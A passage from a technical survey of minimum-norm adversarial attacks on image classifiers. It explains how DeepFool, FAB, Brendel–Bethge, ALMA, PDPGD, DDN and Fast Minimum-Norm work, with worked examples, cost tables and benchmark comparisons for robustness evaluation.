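In their comparison of losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, a total of 200,000 steps per adversarial example. They note that a run usually comes close to its final result within 1,000 steps, and that they used 10,000 for completeness. Later studies mostly use nine values. In 2018, Rony and colleagues tested the attack with 10,000 steps per value and a rule that stops unproductive runs early. It needed on average 54,007 gradients per MNIST image, 36,009 per CIFAR-10 image and 21,309 per ImageNet image. The 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours on one graphics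 card.

Shortening the search made the distances much larger, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the shortened versions for the dataset. On the same ImageNet images, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.47 with the full search, 0.99 with a single fixed weight and at most 100 steps, and 1.58 with four weights and 25 steps each. Splitting 100 steps among four weights left too few steps for any of them to work well.

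The attack is still used despite the computation it requires. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says it is often a stronger benchmark for defences than the single-step fast gradient sign method.

### Stepping to an estimated boundary

DeepFool avoids the weight altogether by treating the network as linear at each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute an estimated distance to the boundary for every wrong class k:

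(f_y − f_k) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_k‖_q,

with all scores and gradients taken at the current point, and q as the index of the dual norm. The attack moves straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the estimates there, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary instead of past it.

Each DeepFool step needs one forward pass and one backward pass per class, which means ten backward passes for a ten-class model and 1,000 for an ImageNet model, unless the evaluator considers fewer classes. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), CleverHans lets the evaluator set the number of classes, and DeepFool cannot target a chosen class.

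DeepFool is fast because it needs few steps. On one MNIST network it found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and took 110 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with more than four seconds for L-BFGS. But it stops at the first error it finds. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, where the true distance was 0.25, DeepFool would step to 0.5, extend the perturbation to 0.51 and stop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

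Even when the linear estimate is exact, DeepFool's steps can lead to a point on the boundary that isn't the nearest to the original image x. Suppose x has two pixels, the current perturbation is (0.4, 0), and the estimated boundary is the line 0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ = 0.5. DeepFool moves to (0.556, 0.208), the point on the line nearest to its current position, which gives a perturbation of length 0.594. The point on the line nearest to x is (0.3, 0.4), a perturbation of length 0.5.

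Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, therefore compute both points and move to a weighted average of them. Their attack, known as FAB, gives the point nearest to x the weight

α = min(a / (a + b), α_max),

where a is the distance from the current point to the estimated boundary and b is the distance from x to it. In the example a is 0.26 and b is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.34. With a cap α_max of 0.1, a value that they use in one of their experiments, the next perturbation is (0.530, 0.227), with length 0.577. The cap keeps the search near its current position, where the linear estimate is most reliable. FAB also lengthens both moves slightly, to help the search across the true boundary.

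Each time the model misclassifies the current point, FAB records the perturbation, shrinks it to 90% of its length and continues from there. The search therefore crosses the boundary repeatedly as it moves towards x. After the last step, FAB uses three more forward passes to refine the best result along the straight line back to x. Optional restarts begin at random points whose distance from x is half the smallest distance found so far.

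FAB also accounts for the valid pixel range when it projects onto the estimated boundary, by finding the nearest point that lies both on that boundary and within the range. DeepFool ignores the range when it projects, so its step can produce an invalid image or, after clipping, fall short of the estimated boundary. FAB's projection takes about as much computation as sorting the pixels, which is small compared with a pass through a deep network. If no point satisfies both conditions, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range closest to the estimated boundary.

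Multiplying all scores by 10 does not change either attack's steps, because the factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of the distance estimate and cancels. FAB also has no step size to tune, and Croce and Hein credit these two properties for its resistance to gradient masking.

Published counts of FAB's backward passes differ. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per step. But choosing the nearest class requires the gradient of every class, and Rony and colleagues measured 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes for 100 steps on ten-class models. A targeted version fixes one wrong class per run, so a single backward pass gives the gradient of the difference between that class's score and the correct class's. The evaluator repeats the run for several classes and keeps the smallest perturbation. On ImageNet, 100 steps of this version took 1,810 forward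 and 900 backward passes, which corresponds to nine runs.

### Walking along the boundary from the far side

Most attacks start at or near the original image x and move outwards. The Brendel–Bethge attack instead starts from a point that the model already misclassifies, often far from x, and follows the decision boundary towards x. The starting point can be an image from any other class if the attack is untargeted, but it must belong to the target class if the attack is targeted.

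At each step, the attack uses the gradient to approximate the boundary near its current position by a flat surface. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the point closest to x that is a valid image, lies on this surface and is within a limited distance of the current position. The distance limit, or trust region, keeps the step within the area where the flat approximation is accurate. The attack can minimise any of the four norms by changing how it measures closeness to x.

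Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) argue in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* that gradients are most likely to be informative near the boundary. Their attack stays there throughout, so it never has to cross the flat region that can surround a confidently classified image. It can still follow the boundary to a point that is only locally the closest to the image, and a different starting point may give a different result.

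The Brendel–Bethge attack takes much longer per step than Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack, although both need only one forward and one backward pass. DDN does almost no other computation, and Brendel–Bethge's extra time goes mainly into the optimisation problem. When Matyasko and Chau ran both attacks for 1,000 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Brendel–Bethge took 1,327 seconds and DDN took 165. On a subset of ImageNet classes, with larger images, each Brendel–Bethge step took about thirty times as long. Rony and colleagues left the attack out of their 2020 comparison because the official code kept crashing.

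### Bisection with a fixed-radius attack

A fixed-radius attack can also measure a minimum distance if the evaluator runs it at several radii. The search starts with an interval from 0 to a radius R at which the attack succeeds, and runs the attack at the midpoint. If the attack succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the interval, and if it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Each run at a midpoint halves the interval, so ten runs leave an interval of length R/1024. At 100 steps per run, they take 1,000 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

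This precision assumes that every run succeeds whenever success is possible. Suppose R is 1 and the true minimum distance is 0.30. The attack should succeed at 0.5, fail at 0.25, succeed at 0.375, and so on. After ten runs the upper end of the interval is 0.301.

If the first run, at 0.5, fails even though adversarial examples exist within that radius, the search discards the lower half of the interval, which contains the answer. The nine remaining runs then all succeed, and the upper end falls to 0.501. This is still a valid upper bound, but it is 67% too high. The interval is as narrow as before, so its width does not reveal the mistake.

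If the later runs all succeed, a false failure raises the answer to roughly the radius at which it occurred. False failures just above the true minimum therefore add little error, and they are the most common kind in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues. The error is large when an attack fails far above the minimum, for instance because the gradient is useless or leads towards the wrong part of the boundary. An evaluator can catch some of these cases by recording the actual norm of every adversarial example. If any norm is below the lower end of the interval, an earlier failure must have been false.

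In practice, bisection can take many more than 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues bisected APGD, a fixed-radius attack that is also part of AutoAttack, until they knew the ℓ2 radius to within 0.01. This took about 12,300 forward passes and 12,300 backward passes per image on MNIST, and about 5,300 of each on CIFAR-10.

An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at only a few radii can skip the bisection. Matyasko and Chau ran projected gradient descent at five radii and used the fact that an adversarial example within one radius is also within every larger one. An evaluator who starts at the smallest radius and works up therefore has to attack, in each round, only the inputs still classified correctly after the previous one.

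### Adjusting the weight within one run

In the linear example, the smallest sufficient penalty weight was 2m/g². This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the size term and the loss exactly balance at the boundary. Penalty methods find it by trial and error, with a full run for each guess, whereas multiplier methods estimate it step by step during the search for the perturbation.

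ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony, Granger and colleagues, first divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The result, d, does not change when all the scores grow tenfold. It is at most 1, and negative exactly when the model errs. ALMA then takes gradient steps to reduce

D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ),

where D is the chosen distance, μ is the current multiplier, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty P bends. The penalty is

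P = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0, and P = μd/(1 − ρd) if d < 0.

At every step, ALMA computes the slope of P with respect to d. It uses this slope to update the multiplier:

new μ = α · old μ + (1 − α) · slope.

With μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9, if the image is still correctly classified with d = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If the model misclassifies the image with d = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94. The weight on misclassification therefore grows while the attack is failing and shrinks once it succeeds. Every ten steps, ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example yet and d has not fallen by at least 5%.

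Textbook versions of the method nearly solve the inner problem before each change to μ, which takes too many steps for an attack. Updating μ at every step is faster but makes μ fluctuate, so the attack averages its values using α. For one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it.

ALMA works with any distance that has a usable gradient. Rony and colleagues tested it with ℓ1, ℓ2 and two measures of visible difference: CIEDE2000, which compares colours, and LPIPS, which compares the internal features of a neural network. With 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions found an adversarial example for every image on every model. On CIFAR-10, ALMA's median ℓ2 distance, averaged over three models, was 0.38. Bisection reached the same median but used more than five times as many passes. On ImageNet under ℓ1, ALMA's median was 12.1, well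 above FAB's 8.9, although FAB failed on about 11% of the images.

With 100 steps, a tenth of the budget, the ℓ2 median on CIFAR-10 rose only to 0.40, while the ℓ1 median on ImageNet rose to 19.8. The smaller budget was therefore nearly enough on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

PDPGD, the primal-dual attack of Matyasko and Chau, uses a simpler rule for the weights. It minimises

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · ln(1 + eᴸ), where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

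After each step, the attack raises λ₂ by a factor if the model still classifies the input correctly, lowers it if the model misclassifies the input, and rescales both weights so they add up to 1. Unlike ALMA's rule, this one depends only on whether the attack has succeeded, not on how far the point is from the boundary.

The other half of the method deals with norms that are not smooth. Each step follows the gradient of the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, a formula that shrinks the perturbation in the way that suits the norm. For the perturbation (0.30, 0.29, 0.10) and a shrinkage setting of 0.02, the operators give these results:

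| Norm | Perturbation after shrinking | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | (0.30, 0.29, 0) | Changes smaller than √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 become zero |
| ℓ1 | (0.28, 0.27, 0.08) | Every change moves 0.02 towards zero |
| ℓ2 | (0.286, 0.276, 0.095) | The total length falls by 0.02 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.285, 0.285, 0.10) | The largest changes fall to a common level |

Unlike an ordinary gradient step, the operator lowers both large entries at once under ℓ∞. It needs no extra pass through the model.

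Matyasko and Chau tested PDPGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset under all four norms. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and norm, it lowered average robust accuracy more than any other attack in their comparison. The exception was ℓ∞ on the ImageNet subset, where projected gradient descent lowered accuracy to 27.4% and PDPGD to 27.5%.

Each run has 500 steps. The best results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 100 random restarts, or about 50,000 steps per image, as many as a typical Carlini–Wagner search. Fewer restarts gave most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, average robust accuracy was 36.1% with ten restarts and 35.9% with a hundred. Under ℓ0 the extra restarts mattered more, lowering average robust accuracy from 27.3% to 25.0%.

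### Costs side by side

In the table below, K is the number of classes whose gradients the attack computes. The number of steps per run ranges from a few for DeepFool to 10,000 for a thorough Carlini–Wagner search.

| Method | Forward / backward passes per step | Other work per step | Runs per input | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | At least 1 / 1 | Optimiser's own update | One per weight | ℓ2 |
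| Carlini–Wagner | 1 / 1 | Negligible | One per weight, usually 9 | ℓ2, with variants for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ |
| Elastic-net (EAD) | 1 to 2 / 1 | Thresholding | One per weight, usually 9 | ℓ1 |
| DeepFool | 1 / K | Negligible | 1 | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other ℓp with p ≥ 1 |
| FAB | 2 / K | Projection within the pixel range | 1, plus optional restarts | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| FAB, targeted version | 2 / 1 | Projection within the pixel range | One per target class | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
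| Brendel–Bethge | 1 / 1 | Constrained optimisation problem | One per misclassified starting point | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Bisection | 1 / 1 | Projection onto the radius | About 10 | Those of the fixed-radius attack |
| ALMA | 1 / 1 | Multiplier update | 1 | ℓ1, ℓ2, CIEDE2000, LPIPS |
| PDPGD | 1 / 1 | Weight update and shrinking | 1, plus up to 100 restarts | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |

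## Adapting the norm constraint during the attack

Bisection starts a new fixed-radius run for every radius it tests. An attack with an adaptive norm constraint instead changes the radius after every gradient step, so a single run searches for both a good direction and a short distance. It has no penalty weight to tune, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass.

Rony and colleagues published the first of the two central algorithms, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), in 2018. It works only for the ℓ2 norm. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues published Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which keeps the outline of DDN and extends it to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

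### Decoupled Direction and Norm

DDN tracks a perturbation δ and a radius ε. At each step, the radius changes by a fraction γ, and the gradient step has length α.

1. Start at the original image, with δ = 0 and ε = 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at x + δ, scale it to ℓ2 length α and add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the model misclassified the image before line 2 moved it, and by 1 + γ if it did not.
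4. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε.
5. Clip every pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until K steps have run, then return the shortest perturbation that caused an error.

A targeted attack uses the cross-entropy for the target class and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it. The forward pass in line 2 also shows whether the current image fools the model, so the test in line 3 needs no extra pass.

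Suppose the current perturbation δ is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and causes an error. The gradient points along the first pixel, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.05. Line 2 moves δ to (0.4, 0.4). Line 3 lowers the radius to 0.475, and line 4 shortens δ to (0.336, 0.336). The gradient changed only the direction of δ, and the length fell from 0.5 to 0.475 only because the old perturbation caused an error.

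The cross-entropy gradient is very weak at a confidently classified image, so line 2 scales it to give every step the chosen length. Rony and colleagues lower α from 1 to 0.01 over the run but keep γ at 0.05. In their experiments, they also round the image to 256 brightness levels at every step so that the result is a valid 8-bit image. Their printed listing adds each gradient to a δ that is never rescaled, but their description takes each step from the rescaled image, as the algorithm here does.

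### Why one success and one failure shrink the radius

Once DDN has found the direction of a locally nearest error, the sphere of radius ε around x is tangent to the decision boundary. The gradient then points the same way as δ, so adding it changes only the length of δ, which line 4 overrides. From then on, the direction of δ stays fixed, and changes in ε move x + δ back and forth across the boundary.

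One success and one failure multiply the radius by

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ².

With γ = 0.05, the product (1 − γ)(1 + γ) is 0.9975, so each pair of one decrease and one increase lowers the radius by 0.25%. If the boundary is at 0.2 and DDN succeeds at 0.205, it next fails at 0.1948 and succeeds at 0.2045, then fails at 0.1943 and succeeds at 0.2040. After nine such pairs, it succeeds at 0.2004.

The small downward drift makes the search precise. If a failure exactly undid a success, the radius would alternate between the same two values. With the drift, the successful radii shrink until the next one would fall below the true distance d along that direction. The last successful radius is therefore less than d/(1 − γ²), which is at most 0.25% too long for γ = 0.05. A failure just below d raises the radius to just under 1.05d, and the descent from there takes at most 20 success-failure pairs,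 or 40 steps.

Rony and colleagues chose γ so that the radius could shrink far enough in the available steps. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one pixel by one level, which is an ℓ2 distance of 1/255. Rounding turns any change between half a level and one and a half levels into exactly one level, so the radius must be able to fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.006. Starting from ε₀, this requires

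ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255.

For ε₀ = 1 and 100 steps, γ must be about 0.05. For 1,000 steps, 0.0052 would satisfy the same condition, but the longer runs also used 0.05.

Adjusting a poorly chosen starting radius can use up much of a short run. With γ = 0.05, going from 1 to 0.13, roughly the median distance that DDN found on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, takes about 40 successes in a row. The attack library Foolbox uses the original starting radius of 1 and 100 steps by default. The DDN version in SecML-Torch's `secmlt.adv.evasion` package starts at 8/255, or about 0.031, which is the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 but very small for an ℓ2 radius. With the same γ, it needs 57 failures in a row to get past 0.5. Two evaluators who both report "DDN, 100 steps" may therefore have spent their steps quite differently if they relied on different libraries' default radii.

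### Fast Minimum-Norm

Pintor and colleagues restate the minimum-norm problem with the radius as a variable of its own:

minimise ε over ε and δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, L(x + δ, y) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

FMN alternates between updating the radius (lines 3 to 5 in the listing below) and updating the perturbation (lines 6 to 8).

1. Set δ = 0 and ε = 0, and record the best size so far as infinite.
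2. Compute the margin loss L at x + δ and its gradient g.
3. If L ≥ 0 and no earlier point caused an error, set ε to ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖g‖_q.
4. If L ≥ 0 but an earlier point did cause an error, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
5. If L < 0, store δ if it is no larger than the best so far. Then set ε to (1 − γ)ε or the best size, whichever is smaller.
6. Subtract α·g/‖g‖₂ from δ.
7. If δ is larger than ε, project it onto the set of perturbations of size ε or less.
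8. Clip every pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
9. Repeat lines 2 to 8 until K steps have run, then return x plus the best δ.

Until the first success, line 3 recomputes the radius at every step by adding the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which uses the dual norm of the gradient, to the current size of δ. The radius can therefore reach the right order of magnitude in one step instead of through a series of 5% changes.

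The 2021 paper initializes the radius to 0, and a 2024 follow-up initializes it to infinity. The choice does not affect the run. If the model classifies x correctly, line 3 replaces the initial value before the attack uses it. If the model misclassifies x, the best size is 0, and line 5 sets the radius to 0 in both versions.

After the first success, a failure probably means that the radius is only slightly too small, so line 4 raises it by a small fraction instead of making a new estimate. After a success, line 5 lowers the radius to test whether a smaller perturbation also works.

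The cap in line 5 matters most after a bad first estimate. If L is 5 and the gradient has length 0.01, the estimated ℓ2 distance is 500, although no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart. A radius that large doesn't constrain the search, so δ follows the gradient. If δ crosses the boundary at a length of 3, the cap immediately sets the radius to 3. Without the cap, multiplying by 0.95 would only reduce the radius to 475, and it would take about a hundred successes to reach 3.

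Both γ and α shrink during the run. For γ the formula is

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where γ₀ is the initial value, γ_K is the final value and k is the current step. The same formula gives α. The curve is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. With γ₀ = 0.05, γ_K = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, γ is still 0.049 after 100 steps, then 0.025 after 500 and 0.0013 after 900.

The printed listing omits some details. It tests each point at the start of the next step, so using the last point requires a final forward pass to test it. For a targeted attack, the listing reverses the sign of the gradient but doesn't change the success test, which must also change.

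The update can also stall on a linear classifier. The estimate is exact in that case, so δ lands where L is exactly 0. Line 3 counts this as a failure and adds 0/‖g‖ to the radius, which leaves it unchanged. The run would never cross the boundary without rounding error or a small overshoot, such as the 2% that DeepFool adds.

### Projection and clipping

Line 7 is the main part of the perturbation step that depends on the norm. For the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), the projections work as follows.

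| Norm | Radius | Projected perturbation | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | (0.5, −0.3, 0) | Keep the ε largest changes |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | (0.35, −0.15, 0) | Move every change towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to ε |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | (0.338, −0.203, 0.068) | Scale the whole perturbation to length ε |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | Limit each change to ε |

The ℓ1 projection first requires finding the common amount, which is 0.15 here. This is more than the third change, so that change becomes zero. Pintor and colleagues use an existing efficient algorithm for this calculation. None of the projections requires a pass through the model.

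ℓ0 fits the scheme less neatly. A radius of 10 pixels becomes 9.5 after one success with γ = 0.05, so the program has to round before it decides how many pixels to keep. ℓ0 also has no dual norm for the first estimate. One workable substitute is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, changing one pixel of a linear classifier lowers L by at most that amount, and dividing L by it gives a lower bound on the number of pixels.

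The gradient step in line 6 has ℓ2 length α, whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equally strong gradients, a step of ℓ2 length 1 changes each pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036. An ℓ∞ attack therefore needs a larger α than an ℓ2 attack to move a comparable distance in its own norm.

Clipping comes last, after the projection, and cannot push δ back outside the norm constraint. Because x lies within the valid range, clipping can only move a pixel towards its original value, so no entry of δ grows in magnitude. But clipping can leave the norm of δ below the radius. The same is true of DDN, which clips after rescaling. An evaluator should therefore report the measured norm of δ rather than the radius.

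### Starting from a misclassified image

Like the Brendel–Bethge attack, FMN can start from the far side of the boundary, at an image x_init that the model assigns to a class other than the true class of x (or, in a targeted attack, to the target class).

The difference between x and x_init is usually much larger than necessary, so FMN runs a ten-step binary search for the smallest radius at which the projected difference still causes an error. Under ℓ2, the search moves along the straight line between x and x_init. Under ℓ0, it copies pixels from x_init into x, starting with those that differ most. The main loop then starts with the perturbation and radius from this search, so the best size is finite from the start.

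The search uses ten forward passes and no gradients, and it narrows the interval to 1/1024 of its original length. If the path crosses the boundary several times, the search may not find the crossing nearest to x.

### What FMN changed in DDN

Pintor and colleagues list five differences between the two attacks.

| | DDN | FMN | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the radius | Always rescales δ to length ε | Projects δ only if it is too large | Rescaling hinders the search under other norms |
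| Loss | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Saturation affects the margin loss less |
| First radius | Chosen by the user | Estimated from L and its gradient | No starting value to set |
| Radius step size γ | Fixed | Falls along a cosine curve | Smaller oscillations near the boundary |
| Starting point | The original image | The original image or a misclassified one | A start near the boundary can save many steps |

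The first change makes the extension to sparse norms possible. Rescaling cannot control the ℓ0 norm, because multiplying a perturbation by a nonzero number leaves the number of changed pixels the same. Under ℓ1, rescaling can reach the right size but keeps every small change. For the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and a radius of 0.5, rescaling gives (0.278, −0.167, 0.056), which still changes all three pixels, whereas the projection sets the third change to zero.

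DDN also forces δ out to the sphere when a gradient step falls short of it. FMN lets δ stay inside the sphere, so the search can try several directions before the radius limits it.

The margin loss also suits FMN because it is 0 at the decision boundary, so dividing it by the size of its gradient estimates the remaining distance. The same division would not work with cross-entropy, which is not 0 at the boundary (with two classes it is ln 2, or about 0.69).

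### A run by hand

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5), and a classifier that is correct inside a disk of radius 0.4 centred at (0.4, 0.5). Let the margin loss be

L = 0.16 − (squared distance to the centre).

The point x is 0.2 to the right of the centre, so the nearest boundary point is (0.8, 0.5) and the true ℓ2 distance is 0.2.

At x, L is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The gradient has length 0.4, twice the distance to the centre. The first estimate is therefore 0.12/0.4 = 0.3, which is too high because L falls more steeply as the point moves away from the centre.

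We assume each perturbation step is long enough to reach the current radius. By symmetry, δ always points right, and any radius above 0.2 produces an error. The table shows the same run with two decay schedules, both chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

| Step | Faster decay: γ | Radius | Slower decay: γ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.300 (error) | – | 0.300 (error) |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.210 (error) | 0.30 | 0.210 (error) |
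| 3 | 0.20 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.15 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.194 | 0.12 | 0.216 (error) |
| 6 | | | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 7 | | | 0.07 | 0.208 (error) |

With the faster decay, the best answer stays at 0.21, which is 5% too high. The radius settles at 0.194, where no error exists. After the drop to 0.168, the radius has to grow by a factor of 1.19 to return to the boundary, but the two remaining increases together raise it by a factor of only 1.155.

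With the slower decay, the next two increases multiply to 1.288, so the radius crosses the boundary again at step 5. The error at 0.216 has a larger norm than the best so far, but it leads to another decrease and then to an error at 0.208, which the final forward pass confirms. The improvement needed both the larger values of γ and the two extra steps.

Keeping γ large throughout would make the result less precise. With γ fixed at 0.3, 1 − γ² is 0.91, so the argument used for DDN guarantees a result only within about 10% of the true distance. A good schedule starts with γ large enough for the radius to recover from a large early drop, then reduces γ enough to find the boundary precisely.

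A cosine schedule with γ₀ = 0.3, γ_K = 0.0001 and 20 steps does this well on the disk. The radius crosses the boundary repeatedly, and the best size falls from 0.212 at step 2 to 0.203 at step 11 and 0.2003 at step 15. The last five radii are slightly too small and climb slowly towards 0.2.

On the same disk, DDN with its usual starting radius and γ = 0.05 takes 33 steps to reach 0.203 and 45 to reach 0.2004. Most of those steps are needed to shrink the radius from 1. The direction is right from the first step in this example, so the comparison shows only how many steps a good first radius can save.

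The schedule also limits how much a real run can change the radius near its end. With γ₀ = 0.05, γ_K = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the last 100 steps can raise the radius by about 5% in total. In a 100-step run with the same values, the last ten steps can raise it by less than half a percent. Pintor and colleagues accordingly state that fast convergence requires the step size to become small enough and the run to have enough steps.

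### When a failed step misleads the search

Neither attack can tell why a step failed. Both respond by raising the radius, but the radius may already have been large enough.

Starting the disk example from a misclassified point shows how this happens. Let x_init be (0.6, 1.0), directly above x. The binary search moves down from there and stops just outside the disk, at a distance of 0.347 from x. For simplicity, α stays at 0.1 and γ at 0.05. Some of the steps that follow are:

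| Step | Radius | δ | Distance from the centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.347 | (0, 0.347) | 0.400 | Error |
| 1 | 0.329 | (0.038, 0.327) | 0.404 | Error |
| 5 | 0.268 | (0.148, 0.224) | 0.414 | Error |
| 9 | 0.218 | (0.183, 0.119) | 0.401 | Error |
| 10 | 0.208 | (0.183, 0.097) | 0.395 | Correct |
| 11 | 0.218 | (0.200, 0.087) | 0.409 | Error |
| 12 | 0.207 | (0.195, 0.071) | 0.401 | Error |

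Each gradient step pushes the point away from the centre of the disk, and each projection pulls it back towards x. Together they move it along the boundary, gradually turning δ from pointing up to pointing right. δ stops turning only where the two movements exactly oppose each other, which on this path is at (0.8, 0.5).

At step 10 the radius of 0.208 was large enough to reach an error, but the attack failed because δ still pointed too far upwards. FMN then raised the radius to 0.218, as it would if the radius had been too small. Two steps later it succeeded at 0.207, slightly below the radius at which it had failed at step 10, because the direction of δ had improved.

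A gradient step that is too short can also cause a failure. In the slower schedule above, the radius rose from 0.168 to 0.193 and then 0.216. If α had been 0.01, δ would have reached only 0.178 and then 0.188. Both points are inside the disk, so the radius would have kept growing even though 0.216 was already enough. When δ finally crosses the boundary, the cap in line 5 brings the radius back to the best size found.

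These mistakes do less damage than in bisection, where one false failure rules out every smaller radius for the rest of the search. Here a false failure raises the radius by a fraction γ, and later successes can lower it again. Recovering from a false failure becomes harder as γ and α decay, because the search can then make only small changes to the radius and direction.

Adjusting the radius does not help if the search is at the wrong part of the boundary. In the earlier one-pixel example, the gradient led towards an error 0.5 away, although darkening the pixel would have reached one 0.25 away. FMN would follow the gradient, cross the boundary with a small overshoot and settle near 0.5, a local optimum twice as far away as the nearest error. It would stay there because the attack would fail at every smaller radius on that side, and the gradient would keep pointing the same way.

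A different starting point could avoid this. If x_init were a black pixel, the binary search would find the crossing at 0.25 and FMN would stay there. Starting from a white pixel would lead it back to 0.5. An evaluator can run the attack from several starting points and keep the smallest perturbation, although each extra run takes another K forward and backward passes. Pintor and colleagues ran every FMN setting twice, once from the original image and once from a misclassified one.

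## What adaptive constraints save and how good their estimates are

In 2018, Rony and colleagues ran DDN on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in just under ten minutes. The full Carlini–Wagner search took 35 hours and returned larger perturbations on average. In 2021, the first tests of FMN showed large savings over older attacks, mainly in ℓ1. A later benchmark that gives every attack the same budget shows smaller differences. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, it ranks fixed-radius attacks that use bisection to find the radius first.

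### DDN against the Carlini–Wagner search

The main comparison used undefended networks and 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The Carlini–Wagner rows are for the full search.

| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images | Mean ℓ2 distance | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 857 s | 1.396 | 1.412 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.5 s | 1.456 | 1.451 |
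| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 15 s | 1.424 | 1.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 1,793 s | 0.154 | 0.145 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 4.7 s | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 48 s | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 127,756 s | 0.469 | 0.398 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 594 s | 0.383 | 0.323 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,934 s | 0.362 | 0.319 |

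On ImageNet, both attacks took about 6 milliseconds per gradient per image, so DDN was faster only because it took fewer steps. Increasing DDN's steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered its median by little more than 1% on each dataset.

DDN sometimes found larger perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, its mean distance was 4% above the Carlini–Wagner result after 100 steps and 2% above it after 1,000. These means exclude failed attacks, but failures were rare. On ImageNet, DDN failed on 0.4% of the images with 100 steps and on none with 300.

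DDN's advantage was clearest when both attacks had few steps. Rony and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on MNIST, selecting the wrong class that was hardest to reach for each image. With 100 steps, DDN reached that class for every image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack with one fixed weight reached it for only 31.7%. With its full search, the Carlini–Wagner attack also reached it for every image, at a mean distance of 2.54, compared with 2.53 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

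The targeted comparison on ImageNet is weaker evidence. DDN's mean distance was 0.84 after 1,000 steps, but the Carlini–Wagner figure of 0.96 comes from that attack's original paper, so differences in the images or target classes may explain part of the gap.

DeepFool needed even fewer gradients than DDN on ImageNet and found a lower median distance, 0.27. But it did much worse on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where it estimated robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 to be 93.1%. The full Carlini–Wagner search gave 73.0% and DDN gave 69.9%. Taking the smallest of the three distances for each image gave 67.3%, so DDN had also missed some adversarial examples within that radius.

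### FMN on seven networks

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four networks that classify MNIST digits and three that classify CIFAR-10 images, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. Of the MNIST networks, M1 is undefended, M2 was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, M3 on ℓ2 attacks, and M4 for provable robustness. Of the CIFAR-10 networks, C1 was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, C2 on ℓ∞ attacks and extra unlabelled images, and C3 on ℓ2 attacks.

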